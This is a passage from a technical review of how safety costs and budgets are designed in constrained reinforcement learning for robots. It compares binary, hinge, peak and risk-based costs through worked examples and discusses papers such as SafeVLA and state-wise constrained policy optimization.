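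The Lagrangian multiplier can likewise fall to zero when the cost is below the budget, so a designer who uses the Lagrangian method should expect the robot to use most of the budget if violations help with the task. A barrier leaves a margin, but its size depends on the barrier's settings. When Kim and colleagues made the barrier ten times steeper near the limit, unwanted body motion rose to 0.45, above the limit of 0.35.

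Discounting changes the meaning too. To use standard algorithms, Kim and colleagues convert each limit on the average step into a limit on a discounted total:

d = D / (1 − γ)

With D = 0.025 and γ = 0.99, d is 2.5. The conversion is exact if the expected cost is the same at every step. Otherwise, early violations count for much more than late ones. A robot that violates the constraint in its first three steps and never again has a discounted cost of 2.97, which is over budget. A robot that violates the constraint only in the last 600 of 1,000 steps has a discounted cost of 1.79, which is within budget. The violation rate over 1,000 steps is 0.3% for the first robot and 60% for the second.

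### What each budget implies about the other

A limit on average force also limits how often large forces can occur. Let X be a quantity that is never negative, such as the peak excess in an episode, and let a be any positive level. Markov's inequality states that:

P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X] / a

This is because every episode with X ≥ a adds at least a to the total being averaged. If the expected peak excess is 0.5 N, an excess of 10 N or more can occur in at most 5% of episodes, since 5% × 10 N = 0.5 N, and an excess of 100 N or more in at most 0.5%.

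The bound becomes useless for small excesses. At a = 0.5 N, the robot could exceed the threshold by half a newton in every episode and still satisfy the bound, so a hinge budget doesn't limit the violation rate at its own threshold.

A binary budget has the opposite gap. If the violation rate is at most p and the force can never exceed F_max, then:

E[excess] ≤ p(F_max − f)

With p = 5%, f = 20 N and F_max = 120 N, the expected excess can be as high as 5 N, ten times the hinge budget above. Without a cap on force, the expected excess has no upper bound. The table gives four ways a robot might behave with a threshold of 20 N. Episodes not mentioned stay below the threshold.

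| Behaviour | Violation rate | Expected peak excess |
|---|---|---|
| Every episode peaks at 20.5 N | 100% | 0.5 N |
| 5% of episodes peak at 30 N | 5% | 0.5 N |
| 5% of episodes peak at 120 N | 5% | 5 N |
| 0.5% of episodes peak at 120 N | 0.5% | 0.5 N |

A binary budget of 5% rejects only the first robot, and a hinge budget of 0.5 N rejects only the third. To guarantee the hinge budget with a binary cost, the designer would have to lower the permitted violation rate to 0.5%, and the guarantee would still depend on the cap.

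The cap has to be a physical limit on the robot's contact force, because clipping the cost at 120 N does not stop the robot from hitting something at 500 N. A speed limit can provide a cap, but only for surfaces of known stiffness. The spring formula gives a peak force of v√(km), so an arm with an effective mass of 1 kg stays within 120 N at up to 1.2 m/s on the soft surface (k = 10,000 N/m), but only up to 0.12 m/s on the surface that is 100 times stiffer.

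To guarantee a violation rate with a hinge budget, a designer can start the hinge below the force limit. If the limit is 20 N, the hinge starts at 10 N, and the expected peak excess is at most 0.5 N, then the force can reach the limit in at most 5% of episodes. But a robot that needs to press at 15 N in every episode would have a cost of 5 N, ten times the budget, without ever exceeding the limit. A linear cost is even more restrictive, since guaranteeing the same 5% rate would require an average peak force of at most 1 N.

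The squared hinge gives a stronger guarantee for severe impacts because the same argument applies to X²:

P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X²] / a²

A budget of 5 N² on the squared peak excess allows an excess of 10 N or more in at most 5% of episodes, as does the hinge budget of 0.5 N. It allows an excess of 100 N or more in at most 0.05% of episodes, compared with 0.5% for the hinge. Budgets on the worst outcomes limit these rare events more directly. The true rates are usually lower than these bounds. The bounds hold only if the policy's true expected cost is within budget, and an average over a few hundred episodes may underestimate that cost.

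### Do safety requirements saturate?

A budget makes the most sense if reducing the cost below some level brings no further benefit. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have such a saturation point, and that the budget in a constrained problem corresponds to it. They use this to argue for constraints over multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trades several objectives against one another and has no standard equivalent of a budget.

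The argument concerns total cost, so it supports having a budget but does not favour a binary cost over a graded one. Whether the cost should also have a force threshold depends on where the harm levels off.

If a cup survives any push below 10 N, however often the robot pushes it, then reducing a push from 8 N to 4 N makes the cup no safer. A force threshold suits this case, and a designer can calibrate it from measured peaks. Without a threshold, the robot would use up a budget of 250 newton-steps by pressing harmlessly at 8 N for about 31 steps. The joint-torque constraint in Kim and colleagues' framework likewise takes its limits from the motor specifications and assigns no cost to torque within them.

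Both the binary and the hinge cost have this threshold, but the binary cost also treats 12 N and 300 N alike. Saturation below 10 N doesn't justify that. It requires a second assumption, that harm also stops growing above the threshold, which may be true of a glass that is already broken but is unlikely to be true of an injury.

Other kinds of harm have no safe force. Suppose a gripper's rubber pads wear down in proportion to force and time, and the operator replaces them every week. No single contact is a violation, but the pads can take only a certain amount of total wear before they are due for replacement. A linear or impulse cost with a limit only on the total suits this case. A force threshold of 10 N does not, because the robot could press at 9 N for a whole 20-second episode and deliver 180 N·s at no cost. Tessler and colleagues limited average torque for a similar reason, to prolong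 the life of a robot's motors.

The total does not always saturate. If every violating step breaks a vase, reducing violating steps from 25 to 5 saves 20 vases. A budget of 25 is then a compromise between safety and task performance, and calling it a saturation point would misrepresent that compromise as a fact about safety.

Ray and colleagues' own evaluation does not treat 25 as a saturation point. Their cost rate counts all costs, not only those above the budget, because they consider equal sums of costs to be typically equal in risk. If so, going from 25 to 5 violating steps removes as much risk as going from 45 to 25. Of two robots that are within budget and earn the same reward, they also prefer the one with the lower cost rate. (The rate covers the whole of training, so part of the difference may come from a period when one of the robots was still over budget.)

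Kim and colleagues also consider it an advantage that their barrier keeps discouraging sliding after the robot has met the limit. Saturation is therefore a reasonable assumption for some physical limits, but a designer has to establish it for each one. If it does not hold and the multiplier falls to zero below the budget, the robot forgoes extra safety that it might have gained with little or no loss of reward.

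### What SafeVLA's budget counts

Saturation played no part in how Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, chose their limits. They applied the Lagrangian method to a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a robot policy that maps camera images and an instruction to actions. The robot works in simulated homes, where it has to find an object, pick one up, or do both. Its cost covers five kinds of unsafe behaviour:

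- Corners: colliding in a confined space.
- Blind spots: hitting an object that the robot saw earlier but can no longer see.
- Fragile collections: damaging or displacing fragile items near the target.
- Critical points: knocking down something precarious, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
- Dangerous equipment: touching something hazardous, such as a lit stove.

Each cost is binary. For corners and dangerous equipment, the cost is 1 at every violating step. The other three costs each involve a sequence of events and are 1 only at its last step. The total adds all five, so it mixes time and incidents. A robot that collides in a corner for ten steps gets a cost of 10, while one that knocks a knife off a table gets a cost of 1.

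Zhang and colleagues say that real deployments need costs weighted by severity. They chose binary costs as a clear baseline because severity depends on the setting. For example, breaking glassware in a laboratory is worse than dropping a cup at home. Their framework can take graded costs, but they leave this to future work.

They set the limit at 20% of the final cost of a policy trained with FLaRe, a method that uses only the task reward. They argue that this avoids an arbitrary absolute number. FLaRe's cost on the navigation task was 11.6, which gives a limit of 2.3 violations per episode. But a relative limit is looser when the baseline is less safe. If FLaRe's test costs are close to its training costs, the limits are about 1.4 for picking up an object and 8.7 for fetching one. The same rule then allows about six times as many violations in fetching as in picking up, although the harm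 is the same.

The constrained policy had much lower costs than FLaRe in all three tasks and slightly higher success rates.

| Task | FLaRe success | SafeVLA success | FLaRe cost | SafeVLA cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise this as an 83.58% reduction in cost, which matches the reduction in the sum of the three averages. The third task contributes most of that sum, but cost fell by 85%, 95% and 81% in the separate tasks, so the summary is fair. Part of the gain came from the training scenes. The same training method produced a navigation cost of 5.0 instead of 1.9 when it used simplified one-room scenes without the special hazards.

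Because the budget covers the total cost, it sets no separate limit for any category. Corners and blind spots made up 96% of FLaRe's cost. The constrained policy reduced both sharply, and the total fell from 12.0 to 1.8. The cost for dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065, although Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all five categories. The 0.065 is still below the original model's 0.218, measured before either kind of training. These numbers are small, and a single episode could account for much of the rise. But even a large increase in a rare and serious violation would barely change the total, which is a reason to give such a violation its own cost and budget.

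The budget also applies only to the kind of scenes in which the robot trained. Zhang and colleagues tested the navigation policy with changes to the colours, lighting or materials, and with all three changed together. The cost rose to between 2.5 and 3.2, above the limit of 2.3 in every case. This was still far below FLaRe's 12.4 in ordinary scenes, so the training remained useful.

### Cost beside violations in later work

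*ShieldVLA* (2026) later argues that limits on expected cumulative cost often leave residual violations or make the robot too cautious. Any budget above zero permits residual violations, so they don't necessarily mean the algorithm has failed. *ShieldVLA* instead separates situations where the robot can safely pursue its task from those where it should recover first. It reports a cost 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average across five benchmarks, and a higher success rate.

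*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) reports the average cost and the number of violations separately for methods that choose among a trained policy's possible actions without retraining it. For the safety-trained policy on the task of finding and picking up an object, the cost was 3.5 per episode and the violation count was 2.7. The paper's main method, VICS-G, reduced the cost in this setting by 13% but the violation count by only 8%. The cost is at least as high as the count in all six main settings, probably because one step can violate several constraints at once.

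They also report success and episode length, which show when a robot has lowered its cost by doing less. On the same task, with the policy trained only for the task, a more cautious method called RCD reduced the cost from 15.1 to 3.0, but success fell from 48.8% to 30.8% and the average episode shortened from 134 steps to 96. Shorter episodes explain only part of the reduction, since the cost per step also fell, from 0.11 to 0.03. RCD would still look better under a budget on total cost, because that budget doesn't account for the large drop in success.

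Nguyen and colleagues' most direct measure is safe success, the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task without a violation. In a separate test with the safety-trained policy, VICS-G had an average cost of 3.2 and completed 58.7% of 172 episodes, but only 27.9% of the 172 were safe successes. More than half of the completed episodes therefore contained at least one violation, which cannot be inferred from the average cost.

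## When does one severe impact count for less than many mild ones?

Every summed cost determines how many mild impacts count as much as one severe impact. For example, suppose two policies each run for 100 episodes. Policy A exceeds the force threshold by 5 N in ten episodes, and policy B exceeds it by 50 N in one. Each violation lasts a single step. The table gives the mean cost per episode.

| Cost | Policy A | Policy B | Safer policy by this cost |
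|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.10 | 0.01 | B |
| Hinge | 0.5 N | 0.5 N | Neither |
| Squared hinge | 2.5 N² | 25 N² | A |

A binary budget of 0.05 would reject A and accept B, while a squared hinge budget of 10 N² would do the opposite. No hinge budget can accept one and reject the other.

All three costs are the excess raised to a power q, where q is 0 for the binary cost, 1 for the hinge and 2 for the squared hinge. If one impact has k times the excess of another, its cost is k^q times as large. Here k is 10, so B's single impact has the same cost as 1 of A's impacts under the binary cost, 10 under the hinge and 100 under the squared hinge.

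The multiplier cannot correct a bad exchange rate between severe and mild impacts, because it scales both penalties equally. The designer fixes the rate before training, through the exponent and the threshold. If A's contacts peak at 15 N and B's at 60 N, a 10 N threshold gives excesses of 5 N and 50 N, so one severe impact counts for 10 mild ones under the hinge. Lowering the threshold to 5 N raises the excesses to 10 N and 55 N, so one severe impact counts for only 5.5 mild ones, and B becomes the safer policy.

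### How a robot can exploit the exchange rate

A binary cost gives a robot no reason to soften an impact when the task requires exceeding the force threshold. Suppose an arm must close a stuck drawer, which takes more than the permitted 10 N. A slow push at 15 N earns a reward of 8, and a shove at 60 N earns 10 because it finishes sooner. With a multiplier of 5, the binary cost reduces these to 3 and 5, so the robot still prefers the shove. A multiplier above 10 would make it leave the drawer alone, and no multiplier would make it choose the slow push. This problem is separate from the vanishing gradient far above the threshold, since even a perfect optimiser would choose the shove. With a hinge cost, the slow push is better than the shove whenever the multiplier is above 2/45, or about 0.04.

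The hinge has a different weakness, which is that a robot can trade many mild violations for a severe one. A robot that behaves like policy A uses up a budget of 0.5 N per episode. If it learns to avoid its ten mild violations, it can cause one 50 N violation in every 100 episodes and still be within budget. Training will favour this trade if the severe impact saves enough time. With a plain linear cost, even avoiding harmless contacts can offset a damaging one, because ten touches of 6 N count the same as one blow of 60 N.

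Duration adds another exchange. Suppose a robot acts 50 times per second and presses on a table at 12 N for one second. Another robot hits the table at 300 N for two steps. With a threshold of 10 N, the costs are:

| Cost | Long press | Hard hit |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, summed over steps | 50 | 2 |
| Hinge, summed over steps | 100 | 580 |
| Squared hinge, summed over steps | 200 | 168,200 |
| Largest excess in the episode | 2 | 290 |

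The binary count gives the press 25 times the cost of the hit. The hinge correctly gives the hit the higher cost here, but a six-second press would have a cost of 600, more than the hit. Under the squared hinge, the press would have to last about 14 minutes to match the hit.

### Damage that adds up and damage at a breaking point

An exchange rate is right if it matches the harm. Metal and plastic parts that weaken under repeated loading have a measured one. Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonging Tool Life*, used it to train a robot arm to handle tools without wearing them out. They estimate damage with two standard rules from materials engineering. Basquin's law gives the number of load cycles N that a material survives at a stress amplitude S, where a and b are constants of the material:

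N = a · S^(−b)

Miner's rule then adds 1/N for every cycle, and the part should fail when the total reaches 1. Together, the rules make the damage from each cycle proportional to S^b, where b depends on the material. If b were 5, doubling the stress would cause 32 times the damage per cycle.

The law applies to the full stress, without subtracting a threshold. Suppose stress is proportional to force and each violation is one load cycle. B's 60 N impact produces four times the stress of each of A's 15 N contacts. It does as much damage as all ten contacts combined if b is about 1.7, and about 100 times as much if b is 5.

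To apply these rules, Wu and colleagues simulated the stress throughout the tool and split the stress history into cycles. They added up the damage D at each point and took the tool's remaining life to be 1/D − 1 at the most damaged point. The robot received a reward based on this remaining life at the end of each successful episode. In a task of pushing a 2 kg cylinder, estimated tool life was 1.33 to 8.01 times as long as with a policy trained only for the task, depending on the tool's shape. The robot still pushed the cylinder about as accurately.

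Training the robot to minimise the torque at the end of its arm worked less well, especially with one of the four tools. A low external load can still concentrate stress in a weak part of the tool. A cost based on contact force has the same limitation, whatever exponent the designer chooses.

The reward also has a flaw of its own, because averaging 1/D is different from averaging damage. A policy that does damage of 0.01 in every episode scores 99 each time, and the tool lasts 100 episodes. A policy that alternates between 0.001 and 0.1 scores 999 and 9, for an average of 504, but the tool lasts only about 20 episodes. The reward therefore favours the policy that breaks the tool sooner, and the simulated averages could overstate the gain in real tool life. The physical tests avoid this problem, since Wu and colleagues used real tools until they broke and still found longer lives. (They cut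 small notches in the tools to speed up failure.)

If an object breaks only at or above a certain force, lighter contacts do no harm, however many there are. Suppose policy A makes ten 15 N contacts and policy B makes one 60 N impact. If the cups they handle break at 40 N, A breaks none and B breaks one. If the cups break at 12 N, A breaks ten and B still breaks one. A binary cost counts the broken cups correctly in both cases, provided that its threshold is the breaking point. A linear hinge cost starting at 10 N is the same for both policies in either case. If cups vary in strength, no single threshold is exact, and a curve of damage probability against force describes the harm better.

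### Counting consecutive violations

In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that expected total cost treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones as equal. They propose a metric called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which they calculate as follows:

1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost and divide it by the episode's length.
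2. For each batch of episodes, keep the largest of these values.
3. Average the batch values over a period of training.

They report each third of training separately, and they can restrict the average to the worst batches.

One of their test tasks, Circle2D, rewards a simulated agent for approaching the centre of a circular zone in which every step costs 1. Episodes last up to 50 steps. On the hardest level, two algorithms had the same cost rate over training, 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO had an EMCC of 0.20 and Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) had 0.50. WCSAC's violations therefore came in longer runs, a difference the cost rate does not capture. But a low EMCC during training does not imply a safe final policy. CPO's finished policy had an average cost of 8.28, above the limit of 5, while WCSAC's averaged 0.01.

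The same pattern is clearer with TRPO-Lag, a Lagrangian algorithm. On three of the four levels it had the lowest EMCC in the last third, between 0.18 and 0.22, but its finished policies had a cost of at least 9. It had learned to go straight through the zone. Nine consecutive steps out of 50 give a value of 0.18, which fits a single crossing. Eckel and colleagues advise reading EMCC alongside the expected cost, because a low, steady EMCC with a cost over the limit suggests that the agent has settled on an unsafe policy.

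The metric also depends on batch size, because the largest value among 20 episodes is usually higher than the value for one. On a Safety-Gymnasium circling task, TRPO-Lag had an EMCC of 0.58 in the last third, while SAC-Lag had 0.21 despite nearly twice the cost rate. Eckel and colleagues conclude that SAC-Lag explored more safely, but at least part of the difference may come from batch size, since TRPO-Lag's batches contained 20 episodes and SAC-Lag's contained one. The comparison of CPO with WCSAC does not have this problem, because CPO had a lower EMCC despite its larger batches.

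EMCC measures duration, not force. In a 1,000-step episode, the 12 N press lasting 50 steps has a value of 0.05, and the 300 N hit lasting two steps has a value of 0.002. Long violations may well be worse when the danger is a zone on the floor, but for contact, the mild press wrongly counts as worse than the severe hit under EMCC, as it does under the binary step count.

### The mean of the worst outcomes

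Another approach is to limit the worst episodes instead of the average one. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost of a chosen share of the worst outcomes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) defines it for the worst share ε as:

CVaR = (1/ε) × the integral of F⁻¹(u) from u = 1 − ε to u = 1

Here F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes stay at or below. The table applies this to policies A and B.

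| Episodes included | A, hinge | B, hinge | A, binary | B, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 N | 0.5 N | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Worst 10% | 5 N | 5 N | 1 | 0.1 |
| Worst 1% | 5 N | 50 N | 1 | 1 |

At the worst 1% of episodes, the hinge cost separates the two policies, and a limit of 10 N would accept A and reject B. At the worst 10%, they still tie because B's single impact is averaged with nine safe episodes, so the share has to be small enough to isolate the severe impact. Because the binary cost does not record severity, it is 1 in the worst 1% of episodes under both policies, and CVaR at that share cannot distinguish them.

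These results can change with the formula used for CVaR and the definition of the risk level, which varies between papers. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* also writes CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost is at or above F⁻¹(1 − ε). The two formulas agree for a continuous distribution, but a hinge cost is exactly zero in most episodes. For policy B at the worst 1%, F⁻¹(0.99) is zero, so the second formula includes every episode and gives 0.5 N instead of 50 N. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a risk level of 0.9 refers to the worst 10% of episodes. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contains formulas for two conventions, so 0.9 could mean the worst 10% or the worst 90%.

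CVaR also has a form that connects it to the hinge cost. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, write it as the minimum, over all values of t, of:

t + E[max(0, Z − t)] / ε

In the formula for CVaR, Z is the cost, and the expectation is a hinge cost, which counts only the amount by which Z exceeds a threshold t. CVaR is the minimum of the formula over t. For the worst 1% of outcomes, policy A has a CVaR of 5 N, reached at t = 5 N. Policy B has a CVaR of 50 N, which any t from 0 to 50 N gives. Limiting CVaR therefore amounts to using a second hinge cost, with a threshold that is adjusted during training to the policy's worst outcomes.

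The main practical difficulty with CVaR is that estimating it takes many episodes. In a batch of 100, the worst 1% is a single episode. If a batch from policy B contains no severe impact, the estimated CVaR is zero. *Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025) uses an ordinary expected-cost constraint instead, because CVaR would have required critics that predict a whole distribution of costs, and its risk settings would have needed tuning.

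Comparing WCSAC with SAC-Lag gives some idea of the benefits and drawbacks of using CVaR, because WCSAC is essentially SAC-Lag with CVaR in place of the expected cost. Eckel and colleagues calculated CVaR over the worst half of outcomes and tested both methods on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. WCSAC's average costs were 93, 42 and 75, compared with 182, 57 and 265 for SAC-Lag. WCSAC was safer but still exceeded the limit on all three tasks, and it earned much less reward. Each result averages only three training runs.

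Lee and colleagues apply CVaR to individual steps instead of whole episodes. Suppose A and B have episodes of 1,000 steps, which makes 100,000 steps in all, and every step has equal weight. In the worst 1% of steps, the mean excess is 0.05 N for both policies. Only at the worst 0.001%, a single step, does it become 5 N for A and 50 N for B. A risk level that works for episodes can therefore be far too lenient for steps. (SafeDojo's budget on the 16 riskiest steps takes them from within each rollout instead.)

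The advantage of the per-step version is theoretical. Lee and colleagues prove that their Lagrangian form has the same solution as the constrained problem, if policies strictly within the limits exist for a suitable range of t. They say that earlier work on the CVaR of a whole episode had shown no meaningful link between the two problems.

### Limits at every step

A designer can also limit the force at every step, so that having fewer mild contacts cannot make up for a severe impact. If the excess may never be above 10 N, policy A complies however many 5 N violations it has, and policy B does not comply because of its impact.

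This kind of limit is equivalent to a binary budget of zero. *FISAR* (2020) counts the steps that break the limit in an episode of fixed length, without discounting, and requires the count to be zero. A count cannot be negative, so its expectation is zero only if violations have zero probability. It then no longer matters that a binary cost counts severe and mild violations equally, because the budget allows no violations.

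*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the probability of any violation to a small number δ, because a policy with random actions can rarely meet a budget of zero. In an episode of n steps, it assigns a cost of 1 − δ/n to each unsafe step and −δ/n to each safe step. Keeping the expected total at or below zero limits the expected number of unsafe steps to δ, so the probability of any violation is also at most δ.

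Discounting weakens this guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, a violation at the last step has a weight of about 0.00004. Restoring the guarantee requires an allowance about 2,300 times smaller than δ/n, which may leave the robot too cautious to do its task.

Separate constraints for every state and action are also hard to train with. *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) explains that plain Lagrange multipliers make the penalised reward unbounded and, if the robot has no model of its environment, lead to an infinite-dimensional problem. The paper replaces the multipliers with a game against an opponent that has a finite set of actions.

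### Limits on the peak

If the largest cost in an episode is within the limit, so is every other cost. A single constraint on the peak can therefore replace a separate constraint for each step. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, found a way to write the peak as a sum. The robot keeps a record M of the highest cost so far and, at each step, receives only the increase:

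D = max(0, c − M)

In the earlier trace of the arm striking a cup, the hinge costs during the strike were 2, 20 and 5. The increases in M are 2, 18 and 0, which add up to the peak of 20. The policy and the cost critic need M in the state, because the same force can be a new peak in one episode and not in another. The sum must also be undiscounted, or it will not equal the peak.

This makes the cost independent of duration, so the 12 N press now costs 2 however long it lasts, and the 300 N hit costs 290. But after one impact with an excess of 50 N, further impacts with an excess of 50 N or less add no cost for the rest of the episode, so the robot again has no incentive to avoid them.

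Because the constraint applies to the expected peak, low peaks in some episodes can still offset a high peak in another. Policies A and B, for example, both have an expected peak excess of 0.5 N. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on the expected value still permits violations after training.

The tests used simulated robots that had to reach a goal without entering hazard zones or hitting pillars, with a cost limit of zero. The method brought violations close to zero in tasks where methods based on total cost did not. On a humanoid robot, it had the lowest cost rate of the methods tested but a higher total cost than several of them, because the robot's cautious routes took longer. The tests did not grade collisions by force.

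In *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) deal with rare severe peaks by adding a multiple of the variance:

expected peak + k × variance of the peak ≤ limit

The variance of the peak excess is 2.25 N² for A and 24.75 N² for B. With k = 1, the left side is 2.75 for A and 25.25 for B, so a limit of 10 allows A and rules out B. But the sum combines newtons with newtons squared, so k depends on the unit of force. A designer who switches to kilonewtons has to multiply k by 1,000 to keep the same constraint.

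The formula's guarantee also weakens as the robot becomes more consistent. For a policy with variance V, the peak stays below the left side of the formula with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²V + 1). With k = 1, this bound is 96% for a variance of 24.75 but only 9% for a variance of 0.1. The true probability may be much higher, but a designer who wants a proven 96% at the lower variance needs a k of about 16.

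### The duality gap

Peak limits can also break the Lagrangian method's assumption that the duality gap is zero. For each value of the multiplier, some policy achieves the highest penalised reward. Training adjusts the multiplier to minimise this maximum. The duality gap is the difference between the resulting minimum and the best reward available within budget. In an ordinary CMDP, the gap is zero under mild conditions.

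*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap can be nonzero when the limit is on expected peak cost. In the paper's example, a robot can stop, which earns a reward of 4 at no cost and ends the episode, or continue, which earns 8 at a cost of 0.5 and returns it to the same choice. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expected peak cost may be at most 0.4. If the robot stops with probability p at every step, its expected reward is (8 − 4p)/(0.1 + 0.9p) and its expected peak cost is (1 − p)/2.

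| Probability of stopping, p | Expected reward | Expected peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 25.7 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |

The best policy within the limit stops with probability 0.2 and earns 25.7. But no multiplier makes this policy the best choice. If the multiplier is below 152, never stopping has the highest penalised reward, and if it is above 152, stopping at once does. At exactly 152, both extremes have a penalised reward of 64.8, which is 39.1 more than the constrained optimum. (The published proof gives the multiplier as −152 because of a sign error, but correcting it leaves the gap unchanged.)

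This means Lagrangian training may not find the best permitted policy, even with a well-tuned multiplier. In the example, training would tend towards one extreme, and the multiplier would then push it towards the other. One of these policies breaks the limit and the other gives up most of the reward. Better cost estimates would not solve this problem.

The gap in this example depends on the robot having no memory. Suppose it makes one random choice at the start of each episode, continuing forever with probability 0.8 and stopping at once otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 4 = 64.8 and its expected peak is 0.4, so it meets the limit and closes the gap. Giving the policy the running maximum M has the same effect. The robot continues with probability 0.8 while M is zero, and always continues once M is 0.5, because continuing can no longer raise the peak. A designer who wants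 to train on peak cost with a Lagrangian method therefore has good reason to include M in the policy's input.

Neither policy keeps the peak below 0.4 in every episode, because the peak reaches 0.5 in 80% of them. If the limit applied to each episode separately, the robot would have to stop immediately and would receive a reward of 4.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues avoid the multiplier by comparing two numbers at each update: the negative reward divided by a large constant, and the amount by which the peak cost exceeds its limit. Training then reduces whichever is larger. If the constant is large enough, the best policy under this rule gets at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within the limit, and it exceeds the limit by no more than a chosen tolerance.

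Their experiments do not show how much the gap matters in practice. On HalfCheetah, the cost was a hinge on motor torque. The Lagrangian comparison method limited total cost instead of peak cost, so comparing it with the main method does not isolate the effect of the gap. Another comparison method combined a Lagrangian with a peak-cost limit. It stayed within the limit during training and earned more reward than the main method, but the main method also had to cope with random changes in gravity. When the researchers varied gravity in the final test, the main method earned the most reward and kept its peak cost below the limit.

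## Can one cost register both the violation and its severity?

Adding a binary cost to a hinge cost gives a single number that responds to both. Write [F > f] for a term that is 1 if the force F exceeds the threshold f and 0 otherwise. The combined cost is:

c = a·[F > f] + max(0, F − f)

The constant a is a fixed cost added whenever the force exceeds the threshold, and the second term grows with the excess. With f = 10 N and a = 10 N, the three steps of the arm's strike on the cup have costs of 12, 30 and 15, while the earlier brush has a cost of zero.

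The total still mixes frequency with severity. A cost of 60 could come from one step at 60 N or from five steps at 12 N, and both count equally against a budget on the total. The charge *a* also fixes, before training begins, how much severe violations count relative to mild ones. Five other designs register both the violation and its severity, and each adds something for the designer to set.

| Design | Formula | What the designer has to set |
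|---|---|---|
| Early hinge | max(0, F − (f − m)) | The margin m |
| Ladder of thresholds | w₁[F > f₁] + w₂[F > f₂] + … | Each threshold and weight |
| Two budgets | P(F > f) ≤ d₁ and E[excess] ≤ d₂ | A second budget |
| Scaled termination | Future reward ends with probability p·min(1, excess/x) | The maximum probability p and the scale x |
| Damage curve | Probability of damage at force F | The shape of the curve |

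### A hinge that starts below the limit

With a limit of 10 N and a margin of 3 N, an early hinge cost starts rising at 7 N. It reaches 3 at the limit and 5 at 12 N. The earlier start makes the signal denser but also penalises permitted forces between 7 N and 10 N. The cost does not jump at the limit, so 9.9 N and 10.1 N have almost the same cost.

Some force penalties have no margin. According to *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), FORGE, an earlier method for robotic assembly, gives the policy a maximum force and penalises simulated force only above that maximum.

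An older comparison gives some support for starting the penalty before the limit is reached. *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (2020) tested two penalties on a robot that had to move fast without exceeding its joint limits. The hard penalty set the reward to zero after a violation. The soft one reduced the reward gradually once a joint passed 50% of its maximum position or velocity. The soft penalty led to a comparatively low violation rate, but neither prevented violations. The two penalties differed in both starting point and grading, so the result does not show which mattered.

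### Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning

He and Deng used early hinges to train a simulated arm to push a peg 30 mm into a hole tilted by about 17°. The force limit F_max and the friction both vary between attempts, but the policy receives only F_max, which limits force along the axis of the hole. The policy adjusts the arm's path, its speed and the controller gain, which sets how strongly the controller pulls the arm towards its target position.

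Let u be the force divided by the limit. With the published constants, the main penalty at each step is 100·max(0, u − 0.9)², a squared hinge that starts at 90% of the limit. A second squared hinge adds 25·max(0, u − 0.8)² and starts earlier, at 80%, although He and Deng describe the first as broad guidance before the limit and the second as a penalty for short peaks close to it. The table assumes a constant force during the step.

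| Force as a share of the limit | Main penalty | Second penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 110% | 4 | 2.25 | 6.25 |
| 120% | 9 | 4 | 13 |

For comparison, a successful insertion earns a bonus of 5. Dividing the excess force by the limit gives the same penalty for the same relative excess, so 0.65 N above a 6.5 N limit receives the same penalty as 0.9 N above a 9 N limit.

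These penalties are part of the reward and have fixed weights. The method has no cost budget or multiplier, and ordinary PPO trains the policy. The controller directly keeps the gain in its permitted range, which is the only guarantee He and Deng give. They check the force limit by experiment.

He and Deng chose the range of limits, 6.5 to 9 N, from measured peaks. Before training, they ran a fixed controller 21 times at each of three gains and took the 95th percentile of the peak forces at each gain. This percentile rose by 1.30 N from the lowest gain to the highest. With 21 trials per gain, it is roughly the second-highest peak, and they do not treat it as a precise boundary. Because the limits reflect what the controller can achieve rather than what a peg can withstand, a real application would need limits from tests on the material.

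The main test is binary. An attempt counts as a success only if the peg goes in and the force stays within the limit at every physics step. The hard cases in the table combine a limit of at most 7.5 N with high friction.

| Method | Success within the limit | Same, hard cases | Peg inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 85.8% | 72.3% | 96.5% |
| Policy does not receive the force limit | 82.4% | 66.6% | 95.1% |
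| Different force penalty | 73.6% | 51.3% | 93.8% |
| Policy receives the gain range instead of the limit | 89.3% | 80.5% | 95.3% |
| Fixed gain, no learning | 50.1% | 19.3% | 69.7% |

The full method clearly beat the fixed controller. The differences between the learned methods were not statistically significant over five training runs, and the highest score came from a policy that did not know the force limit. As He and Deng explain, this policy was cautious at every limit.

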